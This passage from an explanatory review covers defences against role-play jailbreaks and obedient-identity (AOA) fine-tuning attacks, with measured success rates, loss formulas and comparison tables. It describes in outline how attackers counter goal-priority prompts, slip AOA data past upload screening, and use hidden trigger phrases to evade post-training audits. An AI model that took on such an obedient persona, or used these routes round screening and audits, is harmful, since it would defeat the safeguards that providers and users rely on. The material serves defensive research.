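A second test combined 217 harmful questions with 15 jailbreak prompts, mostly role-play, from the collection by Shen and colleagues. The attacks succeeded on ChatGPT 46.0% of the time without a defence, 31.3% with the self-reminder and 2.2% with goal priority. The self-reminder reduced the success rate much less here than in the study that introduced it, so its effect depends heavily on which prompts and questions a test includes.

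The researchers also wrote four prompts to counter goal priority, for example by apologising for an earlier mistake and telling the model to put the user's questions first. These prompts raised the attack success rate on ChatGPT from 2.5% to 5.9% for single roles and from 5.0% to 16.4% for several roles. An attacker who kept revising such prompts might do better.

OpenAI's later versions needed the added text less. Across all the attacks, the success rate on GPT-4 without a defence fell from 48.3% for the June 2023 version to 11.9% for the January 2024 version, and goal priority reduced the latter to 0.5%. There is less evidence for current models. In 2026, Mia and colleagues found that a self-reminder still gave the best balance of safety, usefulness and speed among 16 defences on Qwen3.5-4B. But it lowered the success rate of harmful requests only from 3.67% to 1.01%, and these requests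 had no role prompt. On Llama-3.1-8B, a different defence gave the best balance.

### Training the model to rank instructions

Text added to a prompt takes up space and competes with whatever the user writes. Developers can instead build a ranking into the weights.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base versions of Llama-2 to follow instructions about whether to put safety or helpfulness first. They used 10,000 harmless requests and 500 harmful ones with jailbreak prompts. Each harmful request appeared twice, once with a safety-first instruction and a refusal, and once with a helpfulness-first instruction and a harmful answer. If every example had put safety first, the model could have learned to ignore the instruction.

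After Llama-2-13B was trained on harmless data alone, single-role prompts succeeded 92.5% of the time. Adding ordinary refusals of jailbreak prompts lowered this rate to 12.5%, and training on the two goals lowered it to 7.5%, so most of the improvement came from showing the model any refusals of role prompts. Without jailbreak prompts in the training data, the average success rate across all attacks was 56.8% with ordinary refusals and 34.0% with the two goals. Stating the priority therefore helped but did not replace relevant examples.

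This method is risky because it teaches the model to give harmful answers when an instruction puts helpfulness first. Anyone who could insert that instruction might be able to turn off the refusals. Training on the harmful answers also added little protection, since the average attack success rate on Llama-2-13B was 6.6% with them and 8.0% without them.

The instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, ranks the parts of a conversation by who wrote them. The developer's text outranks the user's, and training teaches the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. For example, a bank's system prompt might tell the assistant to discuss only accounts and to follow the bank's rules, and a customer might then paste in a prompt meant to cancel all rules and assign an obedient character. A model that has learned the ranking should keep following the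 bank's instructions. It can still accept a harmless role from a user if no higher-ranked instruction forbids it.

This defence addresses the part of a role prompt that claims to replace earlier instructions. It helps less when no earlier instruction conflicts with the role, as when the system prompt gives only the date and the application's name. The model must then rely on its safety training, or on rules from the provider that rank above the system prompt.

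#### When the role is in the system prompt

Training a model to prioritise the system prompt over user messages can work against the defender when the role is in the system prompt. An obedient identity placed there has the developer's authority. The harmful request that follows is consistent with that identity, so refusing it would break the higher-priority instruction.

In 2023, the Evil Confidant jailbreak worked on GPT-4 from the system prompt but not from a user message. Lu and colleagues also used system prompts for their persona-based jailbreaks, which usually succeeded. These results show how permissive a model may be toward text it treats as the developer's, although they don't test the instruction hierarchy itself.

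An attacker can often write the system prompt. A customer who uses a model through a provider's API is the developer in this ranking, and someone who runs an open model controls the whole conversation. OpenAI and other providers therefore place their own rules above the customer's system prompt. But such a rule only makes refusing harmful requests a higher priority than playing the role. The model must still recognise a harmful request while playing a character, and role prompts interfere with that ability.

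### Training refusals that do not depend on the role

Li and colleagues trained models to make the same safety decision whatever persona a prompt assigns. A pirate may still talk like a pirate, but he should refuse the requests that the ordinary assistant refuses. If *q* is a harmful request and *p* a persona, the aim is that

$$\pi_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid p, q) \approx \pi_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid q)$$

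where the left side is the probability of a safe answer with the persona and the right side is the probability without it. This does not depend on who wrote the persona or where it appears, so in principle it covers the case that ranked instructions handle badly.

#### The consistency loss

The method uses the model as its own teacher. For each harmful request, training compares the model's predictions without the persona to its predictions with it, and penalises the difference:

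$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIC}} = \mathbb{E}_{p,q}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{sg}[\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)]\;\|\;\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p, q)\big)\right]$$

The symbol sg stands for "stop gradient", which means that training treats the predictions without the persona as fixed. Otherwise, training could reduce the difference by making the ordinary assistant as compliant as the persona.

Suppose the model can only refuse or give a harmful answer, and it refuses 98% of the time without a persona. The loss is about 1.48 if it refuses only 20% of the time with a persona, and about 0.01 if it refuses 95% of the time. Minimising the loss therefore trains the model to refuse with a persona about as often as it does without one. But if the model already answers a harmful request without a persona, training on that request would teach it to answer with a persona too.

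To prevent this, the full training objective also contains preference training on pairs of safe and harmful answers, and instruction tuning on ordinary tasks to preserve the model's helpfulness:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PIC}}$$

The weights α and λ set how much the ordinary tasks and the consistency loss count. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on preferences without a separate reward model. The researchers alternated this training with an automated search for personas that still jailbroke the model.

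They justify the loss with a bound on mutual information, which measures how much knowing the persona tells you about the answer:

$$I(Y; P \mid q) \leq \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid p, q)\;\|\;\rho(\cdot \mid q)\big)\right]$$

Here *ρ* is any set of predictions that does not depend on the persona, such as the ordinary assistant's. If the right side of the bound is close to zero, the persona can hardly influence the answer. But the loss measures the divergence in the opposite direction, because the researchers wanted the model to keep the full range of its usual safe answers instead of settling on one. The bound therefore motivates the loss but does not prove that minimising the loss makes the model ignore personas.

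#### Results with unfamiliar personas

The main test used personas based on personality types. A different search method had found these personas on a larger model, Qwen3-Max. The attack success rates in the table are averages over seven sets of harmful requests, and the refusal rates are averages over five sets of harmless ones.

| | Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B | Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless requests refused, Qwen | Harmless requests refused, Llama |
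|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 60.1% | 30.2% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| Preference training only | 44.7% | 15.2% | 6.7% | 16.2% |
| Instruction tuning only | 12.2% | 7.5% | 19.7% | 15.8% |
| Full persona-invariant training | 5.4% | 5.2% | 9.1% | 17.9% |

The full method was the most robust on both models. On Qwen, it also avoided most of the wrong refusals that instruction tuning alone caused, but on Llama it caused more wrong refusals than either alternative.

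The consistency loss accounts for a small part of the improvement. Training without it still lowered the attack success rate to 9.9% on Qwen and 7.2% on Llama, about 92% of the full method's reduction on each model. The loss helped most on one set of requests worded much like harmless ones, where adding it reduced the rate on Qwen from 12.5% to 1.5%. On Llama, two of the seven sets had slightly lower rates without it.

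Many of the remaining successes came from the questions collected by Shen and colleagues, which include subjects such as lobbying that models often discuss freely. With a persona, the trained Llama complied with 13.3% of these, the same rate as the original model without one. The persona therefore no longer made a difference, as intended, but the result also shows that a model trained this way can keep the gaps in the original model's refusals.

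The defence barely affected harmless role-play. CharacterEval, which tests how well models play characters, scores their consistency, conversation and appeal. On Qwen, the three averages fell by at most 0.014 points, from starting values of 2.8 to 3.6. On Llama, they fell by 0.03 to 0.06 points. Average accuracy on general tests fell from 65.0% to 62.9% on Qwen and was practically unchanged on Llama. Most of Qwen's decline came from a set of science questions, where its score fell from 66.9% to 59.3%. Preference training and instruction tuning alone each caused nearly the same drop, so the consistency loss is probably not the cause.

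The test personas were found on another model, so an attacker who ran a new search against the trained model might find personas that the training missed. The test personas also described personalities. A prompt for an agent whose only trait is obedience contains less personality to separate from the request and more direct instructions, so these results don't show how well the method works against DAN or the AOA system prompt.

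### Reasoning about safety before answering

A model can also be less vulnerable to a role if it has to consider the request before it answers in character. The short analysis in goal prioritisation is an early form of this, and Zhang and colleagues tested how much it contributed in their trained models:

| Type of jailbreak prompt | Llama-2-7B, with analysis | Llama-2-7B, without | Llama-2-13B, with analysis | Llama-2-13B, without |
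|---|---|---|---|---|
| One role | 5.6% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 10.6% |
| Several roles | 5.0% | 13.6% | 6.4% | 10.0% |
| Unrestricted mode | 4.2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Restricted wording or disguised request | 9.4% | 53.8% | 13.1% | 48.8% |

The analysis did not consistently change how often role prompts succeeded. Each figure comes from 120 to 160 tests, so many of these gaps amount to only a few answers. But the analysis greatly reduced the success of prompts that restricted the wording of the answer or disguised the request.

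The training data explain this pattern fairly well. They consisted mainly of role prompts and claims of special modes, so the model could learn to recognise and refuse those directly. It had seen few prompts of the other kind and had to work out what the user was asking for. ChatGPT, which had no such training, needed the analysis against role prompts too. Reasoning about safety is therefore likely to help most against roles that differ from those in training.

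Ri and colleagues found that thinking seldom changed whether a model refused, which may seem to conflict with this result. But their models reasoned freely, while the models here had to analyse the request against one stated rule. The models here were also older, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

### Checking requests and answers separately

A classifier can screen the user's message and reject a role prompt before it reaches the chat model. A classifier trained on the wording of famous prompts will miss new versions, as the safeguard on the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 seems to have done. A stricter one will block ordinary role-play, because users also ask models to play characters in harmless games and stories.

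Mia and colleagues found that Prompt Guard, an input classifier, stopped every attack in their tests, including nine kinds of jailbreak. But it also blocked all 250 harmless questions in XSTest, so its perfect score against attacks is not evidence that it can tell a jailbreak from an ordinary request.

Some defences alter the message instead of classifying it. SmoothLLM makes several randomly changed copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses to them. In the persona tests by Li and colleagues, it reduced the average attack success rate from 60.1% to 33.6% on Qwen, but only from 30.2% to 24.0% on Llama. Changing a few characters can break a jailbreak that depends on an exact string, but a persona description usually remains readable.

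Having a language model judge whether the content was harmful worked better on Qwen, reducing the rate to 21.7%. That was still about four times the rate after persona-invariant training.

Checking the model's answer has an advantage against role prompts because a scam letter is recognisable whichever character wrote it. A judge given only the letter never sees the instructions to stay in character, but it can still miss harm that the character's story or manner disguises. Mia and colleagues point out that if the model is acting as an agent, checking its final answer is too late to undo anything it has already stored in memory or done with a tool.

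### Holding the model near its usual character

If a role prompt works by moving the model away from its assistant character, a provider can limit that movement directly. Lu and colleagues did so with activation capping, which uses the Assistant Axis, the direction along which the model's hidden states resemble those of its usual assistant. At each token, it updates the hidden state *h* as follows:

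$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of the hidden state along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the formula adds 3*v* and moves the position up to 5. The method therefore sets a floor, despite its name, and unlike ordinary steering it changes nothing while the model is already behaving enough like the assistant.

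The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions recorded across the role and assistant answers, which was close to the assistant's average. Changing one layer was not enough. The best settings changed 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, all in the later part of the network.

With these settings, the models gave nearly 60% fewer harmful answers to the 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks. The jailbreaks had succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, so a 60% reduction would still leave them working in roughly a quarter to a third of cases.

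Four tests, covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, showed no overall loss of ability, and some settings slightly improved a few scores. But the researchers chose the best of many combinations of layers and thresholds using these same jailbreaks and tests, so performance on new ones could be somewhat worse.

In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen an information broker who dealt in insider trading. Without capping, it gave the user unethical advice, while with capping it still accepted the role but suggested legal alternatives or refused. The uncapped model also moved back towards the assistant after several ordinary requests for explanations, and then about half the time it refused to help with a fake passport. This fits the wider finding that the model's position on the axis depends mostly on the latest message, which predicted 53% to 77%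 of the variation.

#### The limits of capping

None of the four ability tests measures wrong refusals or harmless role-play. Role-play seems the most likely to suffer, because requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant. A floor on the axis could make such writing blander, even when the request is harmless.

An obedient agent resembles the assistant in most respects, and Zhong and Li found that compliance is almost unrelated to position on the Assistant Axis. The agent's hidden states may therefore also stay above the floor τ, in which case capping does nothing. The jailbreaks in the test mostly show how capping performs against characters with harmful aims of their own, so DAN or AOA would need a separate test.

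Capping requires access to the model's hidden states as it runs, so only the provider of a closed model can apply it, not a customer who just sends text. Anyone running an open model can apply the cap, but an attacker can run the same model without it. Lu and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models or models in reasoning mode, so it is unknown whether one direction would describe the assistant equally well in those models.

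## Defences against identity-shifting fine-tuning data

A provider can intervene when it receives a customer's training examples, when it trains on them, during any testing of the resulting model, and when it runs the model and returns its answers. It has more control over fine-tuning than over a role prompt because it chooses the training method and can add its own examples.

The AOA data are hard to defend against because none of the ten examples contains a harmful request. The provider must also make sure that the model can learn honest customers' tasks, so studies of these defences report both how well the model does those tasks and how often it fulfils harmful requests.

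### Screening the uploaded examples

OpenAI was already screening customers' training data when Qi and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023. To see what such screening could catch, they ran three existing tools on their 100 openly harmful examples:

| | Harmful requests flagged | Harmful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 17% | 21% |
| Perspective | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% |

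The screening built into OpenAI's fine-tuning service let all 100 harmful examples through. Better screening was already possible, since the GPT-4 judge flagged all of them, but it missed the AOA examples, as did the other tools.

The judge missed the AOA data because it checked whether an answer broke the provider's usage policy, and a pasta recipe does not. The warning sign is the promise of obedience around the recipe, which a judge will detect only if its instructions cover attempts to change how the model treats requests. In 2025, Xie, Song and Luo gave GPT-4.1-mini a rubric written for this purpose, and it flagged the data. The examples had been public for two years by then, so this result shows that a judge can recognise a known attack, but it is weaker evidence that a judge would recognise an obedient identity that nobody has described before.

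In *Mimicking User Data*, Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested screening on much larger files. They put an AOA-style template around each item in seven public question-and-answer datasets, on subjects such as school mathematics and everyday physics. They report that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 70% of the openly harmful examples from 2023, far more than Qi and colleagues had measured, perhaps because OpenAI had improved the tool in the meantime. It still flagged at most 0.46% of the examples in any of the AOA-style files.

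Testing the customer's model on its task would not have exposed the attack either. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 69.9% of the everyday physics questions correctly before training, 81.2% after training on them in the usual format, and 74.2% after training on them with the AOA template. To a provider who saw only these scores, the smaller improvement would have looked like the result of slightly worse data.

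Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that a screener could easily spot such templates because every answer repeats the same sentences. But many honest customers also want a fixed greeting or a named character, so repetition alone is weak evidence of an attack. A repetition filter might still be useful, because attackers would have to vary the wording to evade it, and the AOA data worked much less well on Llama-2 when Xie and colleagues did this.

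Screening requires the provider to inspect data that customers may consider private or commercially valuable. Screening also cannot catch all the data that weakens a model's refusals, because some of that data looks entirely harmless.

#### What providers accept now

The published evidence on OpenAI's current screening is inconsistent. Its fine-tuning service rejected openly harmful data from Kazdan and colleagues but apparently accepted such data from Xie and colleagues. Both teams trained models on AOA data, as did Yoon and colleagues, so the service still accepted data that gives a model an obedient identity, for models released as late as April 2025. Screening of the uploaded file therefore cannot explain the low success rates on those models, such as 1.3% on GPT-4o.

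OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, while Google Cloud and AWS still offer it for some of their models. The studies described here tested the AOA data on OpenAI's models and on open ones, so they don't show how well Google's or Amazon's screening would detect it.

### Adding safety examples to the file

A provider can also accept the customer's file and add examples of its own, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. Qi and colleagues tried this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with refusals from a public dataset. The table gives the harmfulness rate, with the number of added refusals in brackets:

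| Customer's data | No refusals added | Fewest | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 AOA examples | 87.3% | 43.3% (3) | 40.0% (5) | 13.0% (10) |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
| Alpaca, about 50,000 ordinary examples | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |

Three refusals halved the effect of the AOA data, and ten reduced the number of harmful requests fulfilled from 288 to 43 out of 330. With one refusal for every customer example, the AOA data did less damage than the harmful data (13.0% against 23.0%). This makes sense because the harmful examples directly contradict the refusals, whereas the AOA examples never show the character fulfilling a harmful request. The result also fits the finding that ten refusals were enough to repair Llama-2 after AOA training.

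However, none of the mixtures made GPT-3.5 Turbo as safe as it had been before fine-tuning, when it fulfilled no harmful requests under the AOA prompt. Qi and colleagues point out that the original model had learned to refuse through preference training, while the added examples only give the model answers to imitate. They did not report how often the new models refused harmless requests. Half of the examples in the most effective mixture were refusals, which could make a model refuse far too often.

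#### Refusals in the customer's format

If the added refusals look quite different from the customer's data, a model could learn to refuse ordinary-looking requests but still obey requests in the AOA format. Eiras and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing another language model four of the customer's examples and having it rewrite each refusal example in the same style. If the customer's file uses the AOA template, the rewritten examples show the obedient character declining a harmful request.

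They compared rewriting the safety examples with two simpler methods, adding them unchanged and adding only the 100 longest. The tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat and three of the question sets, each in four formats, which were the usual format, the AOA template and two further formats designed to weaken refusals. Before fine-tuning, the model fulfilled 0% of one set of harmful requests and 19% of another. At a mixing rate of 50%, only rewriting kept the first rate near 0% and the second below 19% in all four formats.

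Matching the format of the fine-tuning data seems to matter more than adding a lot of safety data. Safety examples rewritten to match that format were often more effective at a mixing rate of 1% than unchanged ones at 50%, and adding more unchanged examples sometimes made the model less safe.

The rewriting slightly reduced accuracy on the customer's task and made the model more cautious. On 50 XSTest questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, the models trained with rewritten examples at the 50% rate refused more often than those trained with the other two methods, with both the usual format and the AOA template. Llama-2 was already very cautious, refusing 78% of these questions before any fine-tuning, so a less cautious model might show the increase in refusals more clearly. The provider must also rewrite its safety examples for every customer, although this would take little work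 at a rate of 1%.

#### Refusals tied to a hidden prompt

Backdoor-enhanced alignment, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes each user request look like the safety examples used in training. The provider puts secret text before each safety example during training, and the model learns to associate that text with refusing harmful requests. Once the model is in use, the provider adds the same text before every conversation. Eiras and colleagues instead address the difference in format by making the safety examples look like the customer's data.

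The name comes from an attack in which someone trains a model to behave differently when a hidden phrase appears. Here the provider plants the phrase and uses it to trigger safe behaviour. The defence works only while the provider controls what comes before each request. If customers learned the phrase, they might be able to write training data that weakened its effect.

### Limiting how far the first words can move

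Safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and fine-tuning changes those tokens most. Qi and colleagues therefore designed a training loss, in their 2024 work on shallow safety alignment, that holds the opening close to the original model's and leaves the rest of the answer mostly free:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log\!\left(1 + r_t^{-\beta_t}\right)\right], \qquad r_t = \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

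The model in training assigns probability *p<sub>t</sub>* to the token at position *t* of the customer's desired answer, and the original model assigns it probability *q<sub>t</sub>*. Their ratio *r<sub>t</sub>* measures how much more probable the token has become. The average is over the customer's examples. The provider chooses a β<sub>t</sub> for each position, and a larger value means a tighter constraint.

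#### What the weights do

The effect is easier to see in the gradient. Under the new loss, the gradient for each token is the ordinary one multiplied by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

The two models start out the same, so *r<sub>t</sub>* and *w<sub>t</sub>* are both 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the token becomes more probable than it was originally, *w<sub>t</sub>* shrinks, so further training on it has less and less effect.

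Qi and colleagues set β<sub>t</sub> to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. With these values the multiplier is:

| Token's probability compared with the original model | First token | Second to fifth tokens | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times as high | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 10 times as high | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| 100 times as high | 0.18 | 0.0002 | 0.77 |

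Once the third token of an answer has become ten times as probable as it was, each further example adjusts its probability with 2% of the normal strength. For a later token whose probability has changed by the same factor, the adjustment still has 89% of the normal strength. The model can therefore keep learning the content of the customer's answers after the opening of its own answers has almost stopped changing.

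The limit is relative to the original model's probabilities. An opening that had a 5% probability in the original model can become the usual one with less than a twentyfold increase, while an almost impossible opening would need a much larger increase. This favours honest customers, because the openings they prefer were usually already plausible under the original model.

#### Results on the obedient identity

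After 25 epochs of fine-tuning on 100 examples in the absolutely obedient agent (AOA) format, the constrained loss kept the attack success rate to 8.1% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and 9.1% on Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, compared with 79.5% and 83.6% under the ordinary loss. It reduced the rate even more against openly harmful examples, from 88.9% to 4.6% on Llama-2 and from 81.6% to 1.9% on Gemma.

These results also depended on a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten weight updates. The researchers separated the two effects on Llama-2, and on the version of it that they had trained to recover from a harmful opening:

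| Training on the AOA data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Version with deeper safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 79.5% | 53.9% |
| Ordinary loss with warm-up | 44.8% | 37.0% |
| Constrained loss | 69.6% | 28.8% |
| Constrained loss with warm-up | 8.1% | 3.0% |

On ordinary Llama-2, the constraint alone did little and the warm-up alone somewhat more, but together they stopped most of the attack. The constraint did little alone because every multiplier starts at 1, so the first update is the same as in unprotected training. In the 2023 experiments, three updates on the AOA data made Llama-2 fulfil more than half of the harmful requests. At the full learning rate, the damage can therefore happen before the constraint takes effect. The warm-up mattered less against openly harmful data, where the constraint alone held the attack's success rate to 29.1%.

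The combination with deeper safety training gave the lowest rate in the table, but Qi and colleagues did not find it consistently better. Against openly harmful data, it was slightly worse (5.2% versus 4.6%).

#### Why only the opening

The researchers also tried using the same β for every token. A value of 0.1 left the AOA success rate at 41.6%, close to the rate for the warm-up without any constraint. A value of 2 lowered it to 3.4%, but after training on mathematical word problems the model solved only 2.1% of them, compared with 25.5% before training. With a value of 0.5, the attack success rate was 17.1% and the model solved 34.8% of the problems. Constraining mainly the opening produced a model that was both safer and better at mathematics than using 0.5 throughout.

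With those settings, customers lost little on three ordinary tasks. The table gives accuracy for the mathematics and, for the other tasks, a score based on how many words the answer shares with a reference answer:

| | Before training | Ordinary loss | Constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, summaries of conversations | 25.5% | 51.7% | 50.1% |
| Llama-2, database queries | 14.9% | 99.1% | 98.5% |
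| Llama-2, mathematics | 25.5% | 41.7% | 37.4% |
| Gemma, summaries of conversations | 36.0% | 51.5% | 51.9% |
| Gemma, database queries | 88.0% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| Gemma, mathematics | 28.5% | 63.3% | 63.6% |

The constraint lowered Llama-2's mathematics score the most, removing 4.3 of the 16.2 percentage points that ordinary training had added, while Gemma lost almost nothing.

None of these customers wanted to change how the model introduces itself. If a company trained a support assistant to begin every answer in the voice of a named character, its data would resemble the AOA data much more closely. The constraint might keep the model from learning that character, and three tests on summaries, queries and mathematics would not reveal this failure.

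### Tightening the constraint when the data look risky

A fixed constraint treats an honest customer's data and an attacker's in the same way. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, propose adjusting it during training according to how dangerous the current examples appear. They call the method adaptive regularisation. Its loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(t)} = (1-\beta_t)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta_t = 0.1 + 0.8\,s_t$$

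The first part is the ordinary loss on the customer's answers, and the second is the KL divergence from the original model. Here *t* counts training steps instead of tokens, and *s<sub>t</sub>* is a risk score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0, the loss on the answers gets 90% of the weight and the KL divergence gets 10%. If it is 1, the weights are reversed.

Goel and colleagues describe two ways to get the score. One is a simple classifier that reads the original model's hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. It separated harmful from harmless requests with a ranking accuracy above 90% in every model family they tested. The other uses a separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, to judge how harmful the answers are. The classifier needs much less compute, but the judge can detect harm that depends on the meaning of the whole answer.

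#### Results beside the fixed constraint

The researchers trained five models on 100 AOA-style examples for 20 epochs and tested them on 300 requests from HEx-PHI. They compared their method with the constrained loss of Qi and colleagues:

| | Before training | Ordinary loss | Constrained loss | Adaptive regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2.4% | 18.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 19.7% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
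| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 4.3% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4% | 22.8% | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.3% | 20.7% | 16.5% | 15.8% |

Adaptive regularisation had a lower rate than the fixed constraint on four of the five models, but the average difference was less than 2 percentage points. On Qwen2.5-3B the difference was about two answers out of 300, and on Llama-3.2-3B the fixed constraint had the lower rate. The comparison is also uneven because the team used LoRA for its own method, adaptive regularisation, but trained all the weights for the fixed constraint.

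The attack was weak in these experiments even without a defence. Llama-3.1-8B reached 19.7%, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 84.5% on the same model after training it on an obedient identity. The low final rates therefore do not show that either defence would work against an attack as strong as theirs.

#### Why the risk score may miss the obedient identity

Adaptive regularisation worked far better when the training data were openly harmful. Ordinary training on 300 such examples raised the attack success rate to 96–97% on all five models, while adaptive regularisation kept it between 1.7% and 9.1%. On Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive regularisation prevented about 94% of the harmful answers that ordinary training produced, compared with only about 30% in the AOA test.

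A likely reason is that the risk score measures harm. The requests and answers in the AOA data are harmless, so the classifier and the judge have little to detect. If the score stays near 0, β<sub>t</sub> stays near 0.1 and the method becomes a weak fixed penalty. The AOA system prompt might raise the score somewhat, since models already tend to treat it as suspicious, but the modest results on the two Qwen models suggest that any increase was too small.

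Another of the paper's experiments fits this explanation, because adaptive regularisation did clearly better when the training data contained harm that it could detect. The data included openly harmful requests, which the model learned to fulfil only if they contained a hidden trigger phrase. On four of the models, requests with the trigger succeeded 21% to 46% of the time under the fixed constraint and 4% to 18% under adaptive regularisation. A risk score designed to detect attempts to change the model's identity, like the rubric for GPT-4.1-mini, might extend this advantage to AOA data.

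Adaptive regularisation also needs more information from the original model than the fixed constraint does. Its KL term compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary at every position. Goel and colleagues compute the original model's values once and store them, which takes about 74 gigabytes for 300 examples of 2,048 tokens. A dataset with as many examples as Alpaca, each of that length, would need about 12,000 gigabytes. The provider can reduce this by storing the values at lower precision, or avoid storing them by running the original model again during training. The fixed constraint needs only the original model's probability for the token that actually comes next at each position.

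### Testing the model after training

A provider can also test each fine-tuned model on harmful requests and refuse to release it if it fulfils too many. This doesn't require the provider to recognise anything suspicious in the customer's data. A model as compliant as the AOA version of GPT-3.5 Turbo would exceed any reasonable limit.

However, that model's high harmfulness rate came from a test that used the AOA system prompt. A provider that tests every model with a standard prompt might miss one that is obedient only under the customer's system prompt. The AOA version of Llama-2 was obedient without the prompt, but other models may need it. The provider can reduce the risk by running its tests with the system prompts in the uploaded file.

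A more deliberate attacker can hide the behaviour from the audit by tying it to a trigger phrase the auditor doesn't know. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that each contained the same trigger phrase, together with 100 ordinary refusals. The model then fulfilled 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger, up from 1.8% before training, and 63.3% when the requests included it.

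Defences that act during training can work even when the defender doesn't know the trigger phrase. In the 2024 experiments, the constrained loss lowered the success rate of requests with a trigger from 90.9% to 10.9% on Llama-2 and from 82.3% to 1.9% on Gemma. An audit is therefore a useful check on careless customers and simple attacks, but it can't replace protection during training.

### Controlling the prompt and the opening in use

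The provider of a fine-tuning service still runs the model after training, so the provider can change the model's input or how its answers begin.

#### A different prompt in training and in use

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2024 that customers fine-tune a model without a safety prompt and add one when the model is in use. Requests then reach the model in a different format from its training data. If the loss of safety is partly tied to the training format, it should carry over less to the new one. The method is mainly for honest customers who want to avoid weakening the model's safety by accident.

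There is reason to doubt that the method would do much against the AOA data. The Llama-2 model that Leong and colleagues trained stayed about as harmful without the AOA system prompt, and Llama-2's default safety prompt did little to help it complete a refusal. Neither experiment tests the method exactly, but both suggest that AOA training can change a model's behaviour substantially even without the prompt used in training.

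A provider could impose a safety prompt on every conversation, but this would interfere with prompts that customers had carefully tuned. An attacker would also still control the user's messages and could use them to repeat the wording that introduced the tasks in training.

#### An opening from the original model

Kazdan and colleagues tested a more direct method, in which the original model writes the first 15 tokens of each answer and the fine-tuned model continues from there. If the request is harmful, the original model will usually begin to refuse, so the fine-tuned model continues from the start of a refusal.

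This defence had a similar effect to forcing the answer to start with a fixed refusal, which had cut the obedient identity's success rate by more than two thirds on Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Unlike a forced refusal, it can be used in practice, because the original model decides whether to refuse and nobody has to label the request as harmful beforehand. The same paper also presents training data that was adapted to this defence and got past it.

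Even without an adapted attack, the protection depends on the fine-tuned model continuing the response that the original model started. In the test by Leong and colleagues, starting the response with 50 tokens of a refusal removed only about half of the unsafe answers, so a 15-token opening could be equally weak on such a model.

The method also requires the provider to run two models, even for harmless requests, and every answer begins in the original model's style. A customer who has trained a model to return only database queries might get a friendly sentence first, which could break the program that reads the answer. The constrained loss protects the same part of the answer but lets fine-tuning change it to some extent, whereas with this method the customer's training has no influence on the first 15 tokens.

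### Who can apply each defence

The table lists the defences in the order in which they act. The rates come from different models, judges and versions of the AOA data, so they show the size of each effect but cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Stage | Defence | Who must apply it | Measured effect on AOA data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Safety training that includes recovery from a harmful opening | Developer | 79.5% to 53.9% on Llama-2 | Slightly weaker ordinary answers |
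| Upload | Screening | Provider | No tool tried in 2023 flagged the data; a purpose-written rubric did in 2025 | Inspection of private data, possible false alarms |
| Training | Ten added refusals | Provider | 87.3% to 13.0% on GPT-3.5 Turbo | May increase wrong refusals |
| Training | Refusals in the customer's format | Provider | Near 0% on one of two test sets for Llama-2 | Rewriting for each customer, more wrong refusals |
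| Training | Constrained loss with warm-up | Provider | 79.5% to 8.1% on Llama-2, 83.6% to 9.1% on Gemma | Up to 4.3 points on the customer's task |
| Training | Adaptive regularisation | Provider | From 4.3–22.8% to 0.8–16.0% on five models | Risk scores and storage |
| After training | Audit with harmful requests | Provider | Would catch openly obedient models; a hidden trigger defeated it in a test on harmful data | Testing every model |
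| Use | Different prompt from training | Provider or customer | Removing the AOA prompt barely changed Llama-2 | Less control over the prompt |
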